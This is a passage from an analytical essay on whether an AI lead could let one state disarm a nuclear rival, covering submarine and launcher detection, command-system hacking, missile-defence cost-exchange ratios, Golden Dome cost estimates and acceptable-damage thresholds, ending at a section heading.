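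AI might help find submarines through *sensor fusion*, which means combining readings from different kinds of sensor. A submarine makes a little noise, disturbs the Earth's magnetic field slightly and may leave a faint wake on the surface. None of these signals alone is enough to find it in the open ocean, but a computer might recognise a submarine from several together.

Suppose the search area consists of 5 million patches of sea, ten of which contain a submarine. A sensor that gives a false alarm in only one empty patch out of 10,000 would still raise about 500 false alarms. If a second sensor is equally good and its errors are independent, both will flag the same empty patch only once in 100 million, so counting only the patches that both flag removes almost all the false alarms. However, if each sensor detects nine submarines out of ten, both will detect only about eight. Better ways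 of weighing the evidence can reduce this loss. But if a decoy can fool both sensors at once, their errors are no longer independent and the advantage of combining them is lost.

Pimpale concedes that better sonar analysis would not by itself end the submarine's advantage. He relies on combining radar satellites to detect wakes, laser satellites to search a short way below the surface, and underwater drones to follow a submarine once another sensor has found it. Each method has limits that software cannot remove. Clouds block the lasers, sea ice blocks both kinds of satellite, and magnetic traces weaken with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance leaves only an eighth of the signal. Winter-Levy adds that watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, that most drones cannot stay out for long, and that some sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival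 could sabotage them.

How hard submarines are to find also depends on whose they are. American submarines spread out over the Atlantic and Pacific, so China would have to search both oceans. Russian and Chinese submarines stay in "bastions", waters near home that their own navies guard. The United States would know roughly where to look but would have to search among hostile ships. Pimpale cannot say which search would be easier.

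The Cold War shows that submarines can become vulnerable for a time. Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans had underwater microphones. When longer-range missiles allowed the Soviets to stay in defended waters near home, the Americans followed them there. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s who claimed to "know exactly where they were". Winter-Levy accepts that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines for a time, because the Soviets were slow to adapt, but he doesn't think this ability was ever good enough for a disarming strike. By most accounts the United States has since lost it, even against Chinese submarines, which are noisier than Russian ones.

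A navy can do several things to protect its submarines without building new ones. It can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jam an enemy's signals, change its submarines' patrols and use its own sensors to guard them.

### Mobile launchers

A truck on a road is much easier to see than a submarine. Commercial radar satellites can already pick out moving trucks through cloud, and Pimpale thinks a state could build a constellation that tracked trucks across an entire country without AI. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than human analysts can study. AI can help search it, and Winter-Levy calls picking out launchers a proven kind of task for AI.

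Finding a launcher is only half the problem, because it can move while a missile is on its way. At 60 kilometres an hour, a truck could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the area is nine times as large. A launcher that drives twice as fast makes it four times larger again, which is why Winter-Levy lists faster driving among the cheap countermeasures. (Roads and rough country shrink these areas, but the principle is the same.)

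*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a model, built at the research institute RAND, in which even an attacker that knew exactly where a launcher was would need several large warheads to be sure of destroying it from a distance, or weapons stationed very close by. Weapons that close would alarm the victim long before they were used, and the attacker would have only minutes in which to use them. Geist and Lohn suggest that an agreement to keep such weapons at a distance could remove much of the danger, and inspectors could check it without looking at any software.

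Launchers also have cheap ways to hide. Metal netting over a road blocks radar, and cloth on top of the netting blocks cameras. An attacker might then look for exhaust fumes, and the defender might respond by sealing the tunnels or making the trucks electric. Pimpale points out that by then the defender has built something like the shelters the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned as too expensive. The launchers might survive, but they would no longer be cheap or able to use any road in the country.

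In peacetime, though, Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons, where an attacker knows their positions, and most navies keep only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise attack would be most technically feasible in peacetime. A government that fears such an attack can keep its forces out of garrison and port permanently, though this costs money and reduces safety.

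### Silos

AI has least to add against missile silos, since satellites photographed them long ago. A silo's defenses are its concrete and its missile's ability to launch before incoming warheads arrive. According to Geist and Lohn, more accurate weapons undermined the protection from concrete decades ago, which is why the large nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and trucks. AI could improve accuracy further through better guidance software, and silo owners would then depend more on launching on warning, which has dangers of its own.

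The owner can also dig more silos. The Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2025, and might have 1,000 by 2030. This growth needs no advanced AI, and it forces an attacker to obtain additional accurate warheads for the new targets. Pimpale replies that an attacker with cheap AI engineering might eventually be able to counter each new silo for less than it costs to build. Russia has tried a different solution, a local defence that would make an incoming warhead explode slightly too far from the silo to destroy it.

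### Command systems

A state with all its missiles intact could still fail to retaliate if the launch order never arrived. For this reason, the American command network has more than 150 separate systems, from infrared satellites to airborne command posts. Some countries also have bunkers about 700 metres underground, and AI would not help a bomb reach them.

Winter-Levy considers hacking both the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems and the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but cites Anthropic's Mythos, an AI model that finds flaws in software, as a sign that attackers could cause confusion and delay. Keeping critical computers off the internet reduces the risk, but malicious software can still reach isolated machines, as the Stuxnet worm did.

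The attacker cannot test its software on the real network, since a failed test might look like the start of a war. It would have to practise on a model of a system whose details are secret. It would also need to keep its access undetected for a long time, while the defenders used their own AI to look for intruders.

Even a successful attack on the other side's leaders and communications might only delay retaliation. Pimpale judges that an attacker could delay orders to submarines and mobile launchers, but probably not to silos, because the defender can cheaply bury many spare cables. If the leaders were dead or out of reach, others could decide whether to launch. Geist and Lohn report that the Soviet leadership rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter in favour of one that passed launch authority to officers. Pimpale also notes that killing the leaders would remove the people who could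 surrender.

### Fooling the finder's AI

All these searches depend on AI systems that interpret data about an enemy who wants to mislead them. In 2017, RAND brought nuclear specialists and AI researchers together to discuss whether AI could track a rival's retaliatory forces. Geist and Lohn write that a group of mostly nuclear specialists thought it could. A second group, which included a leading expert on AI systems that learn to produce convincing fakes, disagreed. This group thought that such fakes can fool nearly all machine learning.

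An enemy can tamper with the data a system learns from, for instance by moving its launchers in misleading patterns for years in view of satellites. It can also alter the inputs a trained system receives. Researchers have made an AI system classify images as whatever they chose by changing the images too slightly for humans to notice. The enemy does not need access to the system to do this. These findings are from 2018, and systems have become much more capable since, so they are weak evidence of how easy such tricks will be in the 2030s.

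A better argument for the hider is that AI cannot extract information that its data doesn't contain. If a decoy launcher has the same weight, heat and movements as a real one, no analysis of those signals will tell them apart. The finder has to discover some other difference or destroy both. However, good decoys are expensive because they need crews and vehicles too. A country without advanced AI also may not know which differences its rival has learned to detect.

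Edward Geist has since taken the argument further. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that Geist thinks AI could also design better deceptions, offsetting the improvements it brings to surveillance. Winter-Levy mentioned another of Geist's claims, that some of the problems may be computationally intractable, so that even an extremely advanced AI could not solve them in time. For example, if each of 100 vehicles may be real or a decoy, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far, and caution seems right, because an attacker with enough warheads could target all 100 vehicles without working out which are real.

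### Who adapts faster?

Suppose that only the finder has advanced AI. Pimpale gives rough estimates of how long the main projects would take:

| Project | Who needs it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Covered roads and decoy launchers | Hider | Weeks to months |
| New reconnaissance satellites | Finder | At least 1–2 years |
| A full system for finding submarines | Finder | 2–4 years |
| Missile defence against a weakened retaliation | Finder | 3–5 years |
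| New submarines | Hider | 5–7 years |

The figure for submarines already assumes that extremely advanced AI does most of the design work, so a hider without such AI would need longer. If the finder can search the oceans after four years and the hider's new submarines take more than seven, the old ones could be exposed for over three years.

With mobile launchers, the hider has the advantage, since it can cover its roads before the finder's satellites are in orbit. The hider needs to keep only one type of force hidden. If its submarines become visible but 50 launchers stay hidden, it can still retaliate. This is mainly why Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect second-strike forces to survive, and they stress that the hider often needs no advanced technology.

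Pimpale answers that the finder can keep responding to each countermeasure faster than the hider can invent the next. That is plausible for software, but less so for anything that needs a rocket launch or a factory. Pimpale acknowledges that AI stops speeding up a project once the wait for physical experiments becomes the bottleneck. If tests and construction that AI cannot speed up take half of a project's time, even instant design only halves the total. An AI lead may change from month to month, but an attacker would have to keep it for years while building the hardware.

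Secrecy would help the finder most, because the hider will not cover its roads if it doesn't know that anyone can see them. Pimpale therefore stresses the value of secret surveillance. But the most important part of his plan is missile defence, which is meant to catch whatever the strike misses, and he admits that nobody could hide a defence on that scale. Seeing it built would warn the rival to start hiding, and the rival would have three to five years to disperse its forces.

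The danger is greater if the breakthrough is only in analysing data that one side already has, because its rivals might not notice. Winter-Levy thinks that such a breakthrough could open a more significant window of opportunity than a huge building programme. But it would have to expose every part of the rival's forces at once, and the physical limits on finding submarines would remain.

### Public evidence and secret capabilities

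Some of this rests on information anyone can check. Companies publish their accounts, commercial satellites show what radar can detect, China parades its launchers through Beijing, and the limits imposed by cloud, ice and distance follow from ordinary physics. Pimpale's timetable is a personal estimate based on such facts, and he calls his analysis qualitative because many of the numbers he would need are classified.

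The most important unknowns are secret: how well the United States can track foreign submarines today, how detailed the pictures from its new radar satellites will be, and what flaws exist in each country's command software. In a history that Winter-Levy cites, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realise. This is a reason to be somewhat less confident in public claims that submarines cannot be found. But the country hiding its submarines also has secrets, so an attacker cannot be sure it has located them all, even if it has located every one it knows how to look for.

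## Could cheap interceptors cancel retaliation?

If a disarming strike misses a single submarine, the attacker may still have dozens of warheads to stop. Pimpale argues that a large AI lead would make it cheap to build missile defences for this. But the rival would see the defences being built and could build more missiles in the meantime. The leading state must therefore be able to expand its defences for less than it costs the rival to overwhelm them.

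### An old test for missile defence

At a cost-exchange ratio of 10, the leader must spend ten times as much to stop one more missile as the rival spends to add it, so the rival can offset $10 billion of new defences with $1 billion of new missiles. If the ratio is below 1, adding a missile costs the rival more than stopping it costs the leader.

American planners ran into this problem in the 1960s. Their first serious missile defence, Nike Zeus, dated from when they expected only a few dozen Soviet missiles, but by the middle of the decade the Soviet Union had hundreds. According to Pimpale, its successor, Nike-X, relied mainly on an interceptor with such a short range that a large city might need several batteries, and critics worried that the Soviets would respond by building even more missiles. In 1967 the Johnson administration cut the plan back to a thin defence against China's few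 missiles and small Soviet attacks. A still smaller version, which protected only missile silos, had one working site in 1975, the year Congress voted to defund it.

In 1985 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, set two conditions for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop a shield against Soviet missiles. The defence had to be able to survive a direct attack, or the enemy would destroy it first. It also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that extending the defence had to cost less than adding the missiles to defeat it (a cost-exchange ratio below 1).

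The programme's best-known candidate was Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small satellites that would ram missiles soon after launch. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that it would be cost-effective at the margin. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study of interceptors in space, find that this argument generously gave the interceptors about 600 seconds to reach the Soviet SS-18. That missile's engines burn for only about 250 seconds, and it spends the rest of the time releasing warheads. An interceptor that arrived at second 595 would be too late to stop nine of the ten warheads.

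### Why most of the satellites are in the wrong place

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers, divides a long-range missile's flight into three phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes. In midcourse, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, they fall through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

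The boost phase is the most attractive time to attack, because the flame is easy to see and one hit can destroy every warhead on board. However, an interceptor has to be close to the launch site within minutes, and the launch site is usually deep inside enemy territory or at sea. Satellites in low orbit can get close, but they circle the Earth about every hour and a half, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to help. Engineers call the number that must be in orbit for each one within reach the *absentee ratio*.

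We can estimate this number with some simple geometry. An interceptor that flies at speed v can cover a distance R = v × (burn time − release time), where the release time is how long the defence takes to detect the launch, work out what it is and fire. Only satellites inside a circle of radius R around the launch site can reach the missile. The area of this circle is πR² and the area of the Earth is 4πE², where E is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. If the satellites only need to cover latitudes up to L, they are spread over a fraction sin L of the Earth. The number needed in orbit for each shot is then about

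4 × sin L × (E/R)².

Suppose a Chinese missile burns for 190 seconds, the defence takes 30 seconds to react, and its interceptors fly at 4 kilometres a second, which Stein and colleagues consider the most feasible speed. Then R is 640 kilometres. At the latitude of China's northernmost silo field, near Hami, each shot needs about 270 satellites in orbit. The field has 110 silos, so one shot at each missile would take about 30,000 satellites. Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500.

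Because R is squared, halving the time available quadruples the number of satellites needed. If the reaction time is 30 seconds, a defence that has to hit the SS-18 before its engines stop needs nearly seven times as many satellites as one that has Canavan and Teller's full 600 seconds.

### What would it cost to stop ten missiles?

Interceptors in space are the most expensive part of Golden Dome, the national missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System*, published by the Congressional Budget Office in May 2026, estimates that a shield with the abilities Trump had called for would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The interceptors in space account for about 60 percent of that.

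The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* quotes CBO's estimate that the space layer would cost $743 billion and consist of 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten missiles launched almost together. CBO allows two shots at each missile, so about 20 satellites must always be within reach, or one in every 390, which is of the same order as the 270 in the Chinese example. The satellites would cost an average of $22 million each. At 300 to 500 kilometres, the thin air would drag them down in about five years, so the United States would need about 30,000 over two decades to keep 7,800 in orbit.

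General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says CBO's assumptions about what his team is building are inaccurate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*. He estimates that the whole programme will cost $185 billion. Outsiders can't easily judge between the two figures because the Pentagon has not released the design. CBO suggests the Pentagon's plan may be smaller than the one Trump ordered, cover fewer years, or draw on money from other budgets. Tom Karako, a missile-defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO doesn't know what Golden Dome will cost, and gave it credit for admitting this.

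Even Guetlein has not committed to interceptors in space. He told Congress in April that the boost-phase interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable (Defense One, 2026). Without them, CBO's estimate for the whole shield falls to $448 billion. By May 2026 the Space Force had given 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to work on such interceptors and aimed to demonstrate them by 2028. The Pentagon had asked for about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in the 2027 budget year, but SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that only about $400 million of this was in the ordinary budget request. The rest depended on Congress passing a separate bill.

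CBO was considering a small attack by a country such as North Korea, and it expects that Russia or China could overwhelm this shield with their existing missiles. But one submarine that escaped an attacker's first strike might also launch roughly ten missiles at once, so CBO's estimate is a reasonable starting point for working out what Pimpale's plan would cost.

### Working out the ratio

Dividing CBO's figures by ten gives 780 satellites and about $74 billion for each missile engaged. To calculate the cost-exchange ratio, we also need the price of one more missile. Russia and China do not publish theirs, but American prices for similar equipment give a rough idea. Pimpale puts the price of a ground-based interceptor, itself a large multi-stage rocket, at $70 million and that of its silo at $21 million. We assume that a nuclear missile in a silo costs $100 million. If a Chinese missile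 costs less, as seems likely, the true ratio is even worse for the defence.

With these numbers the ratio is about 740. For the leader to break even, AI would have to reduce the leader's costs by a factor about 740 times as large as the factor by which it reduced the rival's.

This ratio assumes a defence that lasts 20 years, but a state planning a first strike would not need one for that long. The first 7,800 satellites would cost about $172 billion at $22 million each. That is $17 billion per missile, which lowers the ratio to about 170. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence, so it could probably afford this, but the rival could then buy ten more missiles for $1 billion.

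These ratios assume that stopping 20 missiles costs twice as much as stopping ten. It might cost less than that, since the leader would not have to design the satellites again, and each satellite usually gets cheaper to build as factories gain experience. If the price of a satellite fell by 15 percent each time output doubled, a constellation ten times as large would cost about six times as much. Missiles launched from different parts of the world would face different satellites, so a constellation that could stop ten missiles from North Korea might also stop ten from the South Pacific.

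Pimpale writes that a submarine can launch about one missile a minute. In that time a satellite moves about 450 kilometres, so fresh interceptors would come within range between launches.

But the rival decides where and when to launch its missiles. If it puts new silos next to the old ones and fires all the missiles together, the number of satellites needed does grow in proportion to the number of missiles. Savings from mass production might halve the ratio, but would not bring it down from 170 to 1.

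### Interceptors on the ground

Interceptors on the ground can stay where they are needed. The United States has 44 in Alaska and California, meant to hit warheads in midcourse. Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of success. *Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble*, an essay from the campaign group Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space, cites a similar figure of 57 percent from the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which supports missile defence. Both sides of the debate therefore roughly agree on the number, although the essay adds that the test targets were highly contrived.

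If each shot hits with probability p and the shots are independent, the chance that at least one of n shots hits is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is 0.55, four interceptors fired at one warhead have about a 96 percent chance of stopping it (1 − 0.45⁴). At four shots per warhead, 44 interceptors can engage 11 warheads, and a single submarine can carry many more than 11.

The 96 percent figure also depends on the shots being independent. Suppose that one time in ten, every interceptor fails for the same reason, such as a software fault or a decoy that fools them all. If each shot still hits 55 percent of the time overall, four shots stop the warhead only about 88 percent of the time, and adding more interceptors can't raise this above 90 percent.

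Decoys are the most likely common cause of interceptor failure. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and an interceptor has to tell them apart by their appearance. The American Physical Society's study group looked at attacks by one or ten fairly simple North Korean missiles, without multiple or manoeuvring warheads. It concluded that American defences have little ability to stop even these, and will probably have little for the next 15 years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, the group doubted the ground-based system because countermeasures can defeat it and the United States cannot expand it easily or cheaply. These reasons are close to Nitze's two conditions.

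The Physical Society assessed current and proposed systems, so its forecast does not directly cover systems that AI might design by the mid-2030s. But the group also points out that any defence against nuclear missiles must be nearly perfect to give decisive protection, because one warhead over a large city could kill a million people.

Pimpale is more hopeful about ground-based interceptors. He expects AI to cut the price of each from $70 million to about $3 million and to improve its guidance software. One rocket could also carry many small "kill vehicles", each aimed at a different object. To tell decoys from warheads, he suggests firing a laser pulse at every object in the cloud. The pulse vaporises a little of the surface, which pushes a light balloon off course but hardly moves a heavy warhead. The rival could use heavier decoys, but then its missiles could carry fewer warheads. Pimpale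 classes such lasers as high-risk.

These interceptors come much closer to breaking even than satellites do. Four shots at each warhead of a ten-warhead missile would take 40 interceptors. At $70 million each, they would cost $2.8 billion, or 28 times as much as the missile if it costs $100 million. At Pimpale's $3 million each, they would cost $120 million, or 1.2 times as much. However, AI design would hardly reduce the cost of a silo, which is mostly labour and materials. If every interceptor needed its own $21 million silo, the defence would cost almost 10 times as much as the missile. Pimpale would avoid this by keeping many interceptors in one battery.

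But if the rival releases nine convincing decoys with each warhead, the leader must shoot at ten times as many objects, and the ratio rises tenfold. The leader can avoid this by telling warheads from decoys or by hitting the missile before it releases them. Pimpale therefore also wants interceptors in space.

### What if only one side's costs fall?

Pimpale argues that the cost-exchange ratio has favoured the side with the missiles only because both sides paid similar prices for engineering. If one side has far better AI, only its costs fall. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, so the ratio is 10. AI then cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's stays the same, and the ratio falls to 0.1.

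The illustration assumes one interceptor per missile, which leaves out the absentee ratio. If the leader needs 780 satellites for every missile, interceptors at $100,000 each would cost $78 million per missile before launch costs, or 78 times the cost of a $1 million missile.

His longer study does allow for satellites being elsewhere in their orbits when a missile is launched. It supposes that stopping one missile might take 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so stopping ten from one submarine would take 100,000. Each interceptor would weigh about a tonne and cost about $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch, at $100 per kilogram. The total would be $20 billion, which a superpower could easily afford.

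This estimate assumes more satellites than CBO's, but at a far lower price. The table shows how each assumption changes the ratio if the rival's missile costs $100 million.

| Assumptions | Satellites in orbit per missile | Cost per missile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, with replacements for 20 years | 780 | $74 billion | About 740 |
| CBO, first satellites only | 780 | $17 billion | About 170 |
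| The same, with prices cut tenfold | 780 | $1.7 billion | About 17 |
| Pimpale's number and prices | 10,000 | $2 billion | 20 |
| CBO's number at Pimpale's prices | 780 | $156 million | About 1.6 |

The last row is close to breaking even, so the result depends heavily on whether a satellite in orbit costs $22 million or $200,000. AI explains only part of this difference, because CBO's starting price is more than 20 times Pimpale's. Pimpale starts from an official 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, roughly $1 million per interceptor in today's money, and assumes that AI and mass production would cut this to about a tenth.

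Nobody ever built Brilliant Pebbles, so the 1988 estimate has never been tested in production. Stein and colleagues use a similar figure, $1.3 million, to be generous to the defence, but write that it is unlikely to be achieved. Other estimates they collected run as high as $110 million. A modern American ship-launched interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, costs $27 to $30 million. Real weapons of this kind have so far cost roughly what CBO estimated, and a tenfold saving on $22 million leaves a ratio of about 17.

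Launch costs are a separate obstacle, because they depend mainly on rockets and fuel. At the $500 per kilogram that CBO assumes, putting 780 one-tonne satellites into orbit would cost $390 million, almost four times the price of the missile, even if the satellites were free. To break even, the leader would need to launch them for less than about $130 per kilogram. SpaceX charges customers about $4,200 per kilogram on its Falcon 9 rocket, though its own cost may be as low as $860. Pimpale's $100 per kilogram depends on SpaceX's much larger Starship becoming fully reusable. If rockets became that cheap, a rival with its own rocket industry might also learn to build cheaper missiles.

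A constellation with faster interceptors would need fewer satellites, but each interceptor would need much more fuel. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist David Wright that an interceptor able to reach 9.9 kilometres a second would weigh nearly 20 tons. In their model, the constellation with the fastest interceptors has the fewest satellites but costs the most.

Launching the satellites would also take time. Pimpale's 100,000 satellites would weigh 100,000 tonnes, and a Falcon 9 that returns for reuse carries about 17.5 tonnes. The leader would need about 5,700 flights to launch the constellation, and over 1,100 a year to replace satellites that fell out of orbit after five years. Larger rockets would need fewer flights, but someone would have to build the rockets and their launch pads first.

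Pimpale's better argument is that the shield would have to stop only the missiles that survive the first strike. He concedes that defence against an intact arsenal is implausible. The relevant price for the rival is therefore that of one more *surviving* missile. If the strike destroys nine out of ten new missiles, the rival has to buy ten to have one left, which costs $1 billion instead of $100 million, and every ratio in the table falls by a factor of ten. At Pimpale's prices and CBO's number of satellites, a strike that destroyed only half of the new missiles would bring the ratio below 1, but at CBO's prices it would have to destroy more than 99 percent of them. The rival could also spend its money on hiding missiles instead of building more.

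A rich leader might also accept a bad ratio. If its economy were ten times the size of the rival's and both spent the same share on this contest, it could keep up at a ratio of 10. An AI lead that brought very fast economic growth could therefore matter even if it never made interceptors especially cheap.

### Faster missiles and false targets

AI could also make the defence react faster. Stein and colleagues consider release times of 45, 30 and 15 seconds, and the shortest would require a highly automated system. Against a missile that burned for 100 seconds, cutting the release time from 45 seconds to 15 would more than halve the number of satellites needed. But nobody would have time to decide, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch. The rival could exploit this by firing cheap unarmed rockets whose flames look like those of real missiles. Each interceptor works only once,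 so false targets would gradually use them up.

The rival can shorten the available time much more easily than the leader can lengthen it. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were only 5 percent heavier. In the Chinese example, this would reduce the interceptor's reach from 640 kilometres to 280, and the number of satellites needed per shot would rise about fivefold, from about 270 to about 1,400. If the same factor applied to the last row of the table, the ratio would rise from 1.6 to about 8. One of Reagan's advisory panels received an estimate that a missile could even finish burning in 60 seconds if it carried up to 20 percent less payload, which would leave the interceptor 30 seconds to reach it.

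A missile can also release its warheads sooner. Most missiles with several warheads carry them on a single "bus", which drops them one at a time after the missile's engines stop, so an interceptor that hits the bus late can still destroy the warheads left on it. If each warhead has its own small engine, they can all separate at once. Russia tested such a design in 2017. The extra engines add weight, so the missile carries fewer warheads, but Stein and colleagues think countries facing interceptors in space would probably accept this.

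Russia and China understand all of these methods, and none requires advanced AI. Replacing hundreds of existing missiles would take years, but so would building the shield. A rival with reasonably good AI could also replace its missiles faster and at lower cost. If AI cuts the leader's costs a hundredfold and the rival's tenfold, the ratio improves only tenfold, from 170 to 17. China's models are less than a year behind America's, so Pimpale's assumption that only one side's costs fall fits Russia better than China.

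### Attacks on the satellites

Nitze's other condition was that the defence had to survive attack. Satellites in low orbit follow predictable paths, and China and Russia have both tested missiles that can destroy them. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, which found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Brilliant Pebbles at a cost advantage of about 40 to 1. They add that the weapons China and Russia have built probably cost much more than those in the study.

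The rival could open a gap in the constellation by destroying only the satellites within reach of the launch site, which in CBO's design number about 20 of the 7,800 at any moment. Other satellites would close the gap a few minutes later, but that might be long enough to launch a salvo. The leader could fill gaps with spare satellites or give every satellite some protection, but either would raise the price.

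Lasers on the ground can blind satellites without destroying them. Russia has deployed one, called Peresvet, with at least five of its mobile missile divisions to hide the launchers from spy satellites. Stein and colleagues think Russia could easily use it against interceptors. A nuclear explosion in orbit would do far more damage, because the pulse would hit every satellite in its line of sight and the radiation would harm others later. American officials have described intelligence that Russia is working on a nuclear weapon to place in orbit.

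A disarming strike would weaken all of these defences. The attacker would presumably try to destroy the lasers, radars and anti-satellite missiles along with the silos, and a lone submarine commander might have none of them left to use. The rival would do better to attack the satellites before any strike, perhaps while the leader was still putting them up. This would protect the rival's deterrent, but it might start the war that the deterrent was meant to prevent.

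### Weapons that go around the shield

A defence against long-range missiles does not stop a bomb that arrives in some other way. The American Physical Society's study group lists short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast, nuclear-armed cruise missiles, underwater drones and warheads that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit. Russia has worked on several of these, including Poseidon, an underwater drone intended to explode off a coastal city, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with theoretically unlimited range.

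Pimpale considers most of these a minor threat after a first strike. Ordinary cruise missiles need a ship, submarine or aircraft to carry them close to their targets, and few of those would survive. Nobody outside Russia has confirmed that Poseidon works, and he expects sensors able to find submarines would find it too. Gliding warheads can dodge an interceptor in midcourse, but they launch on an ordinary missile, so a satellite could still hit them during the boost phase. They are also so heavy that Russia's Sarmat missile, which can carry 16 ordinary warheads, can carry only three gliders.

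These replies are reasonable for the weapons that exist today. But a rival that saw the leader put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit would have a strong reason to build more of the other weapons, and to base them where the leader was least likely to find them in a first strike. Each type would need its own defence, with its own sensors and cost-exchange ratio. Many would be slow, but a leader deciding whether to attack would gain little if its cities might be destroyed a day later instead of within the hour.

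## How much failure could an attacker accept?

In ordinary war, an air defence that shoots down one in ten bombers on every raid is very effective, because the attacker loses more than half its bombers within seven raids. A nuclear missile is used only once, so stopping one in ten achieves almost nothing. If a country fires ten missiles and the defence stops nine, the remaining one still destroys a city. Premise 2 therefore depends on how many nuclear explosions an attacker would accept, as well as on how well its weapons work.

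### Where does unacceptable damage begin?

American officials tried to quantify this in the 1960s, when they were deciding how large their own deterrent should be. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF* (1966), a memorandum to President Johnson from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave the nuclear forces two tasks. "Assured destruction" meant being able to do unacceptable damage to an attacker that had struck first. "Damage limitation" meant protecting American people and industry if war came anyway.

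McNamara's Defense Department set the level for assured destruction at 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on this period gives the estimates behind that level. A hundred one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 percent and destroy 72 percent. The second hundred would therefore kill about 15 million more people, fewer than half as many as the first, presumably because the largest cities would already be destroyed. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that 400 warheads would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of its industry.

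Two officials who worked on the figures called the threshold of 20 percent deaths a "judgment" that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. Nobody had found that Soviet leaders' tolerance ended at exactly that level. The threshold also reflected cost, because each warhead beyond about 200 added little damage for its price. It helped the Pentagon decide when to stop buying weapons, but it did not show how few would be enough to deter.

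McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought that far fewer would be enough. In a 1969 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that real political leaders would consider it a catastrophic blunder to bring even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be worse than anything in history. The doctrine of *minimum deterrence*, which is based on similar reasoning, holds that a state needs only enough survivable weapons to destroy a handful of cities. China, whose arsenal was small until recently, seems to have relied on something like it for decades.

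These standards differ by a factor of about a hundred. If an attacker expected two warheads to land on its cities, the expected damage would be far below McNamara's threshold but above Bundy's.

*Consequences TN War 1961* (1961), an American estimate, found that 9 million Americans might die if the surviving Soviet weapons that reached the United States promptly hit the largest cities. Poor targeting would probably halve this, and evacuation might halve it again, to a little over 2 million. Even 9 million was only about 5 percent of the population. But many more of the surviving weapons could reach Western Europe, where the estimate was that 45 bombs aimed at population centres would kill about 35 million people. An attacker that counts only the warheads landing on its own soil may therefore overlook most of the deaths.

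### Counting the warheads that get through

Let N be the number of warheads in the rival's arsenal, d the share that the attacker destroys before launch, and k the share of the remainder that it intercepts. Then

expected arrivals = N × (1 − d) × (1 − k).

Suppose that the rival has 400 warheads (N = 400), the first strike destroys 95 percent of them and missile defence stops 90 percent of the rest. Twenty warheads survive the strike and two of them get through on average, so leakage is 0.5 percent. A 99.5 percent success rate would be excellent in almost any other military operation, but here it means an average of two nuclear explosions, possibly over large cities.

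If each of the 400 warheads has an independent 0.5 percent chance of arriving, two arrive on average, but the number varies. The chance that none arrives is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, and the chance that three or more arrive is about a third. Under the break-even rule for a disarming strike, an attacker with a 13 percent chance of escaping unharmed needs a prize worth more than six times the harm from retaliation.

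To have a 90 percent chance that none of the 400 warheads arrives, the attacker must succeed against each one about 99.97 percent of the time, or fail only about once in 3,800 attempts. If the defence still stopped only 90 percent of the warheads that reached it, the first strike would have to destroy all but about one of the 400.

The size of the arsenal makes a large difference. The table keeps the same 95 and 90 percent success rates and changes only N.

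| Warheads the rival could launch | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives | Success needed against each for a 90% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 78% | 99.79% |
| 400 | 2 | 13% | 99.97% |
| 600 | 3 | 5% | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | 5 | Under 1% | 99.99% |

The last two rows roughly match the Pentagon's estimates of China's arsenal in 2025 and 2030, if China could launch every warhead it owned. By building more missiles, China could cut the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed from one in 20 to less than one in 100. The same attacker would probably escape unharmed if it struck a country with 50 warheads.

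### When failures come together

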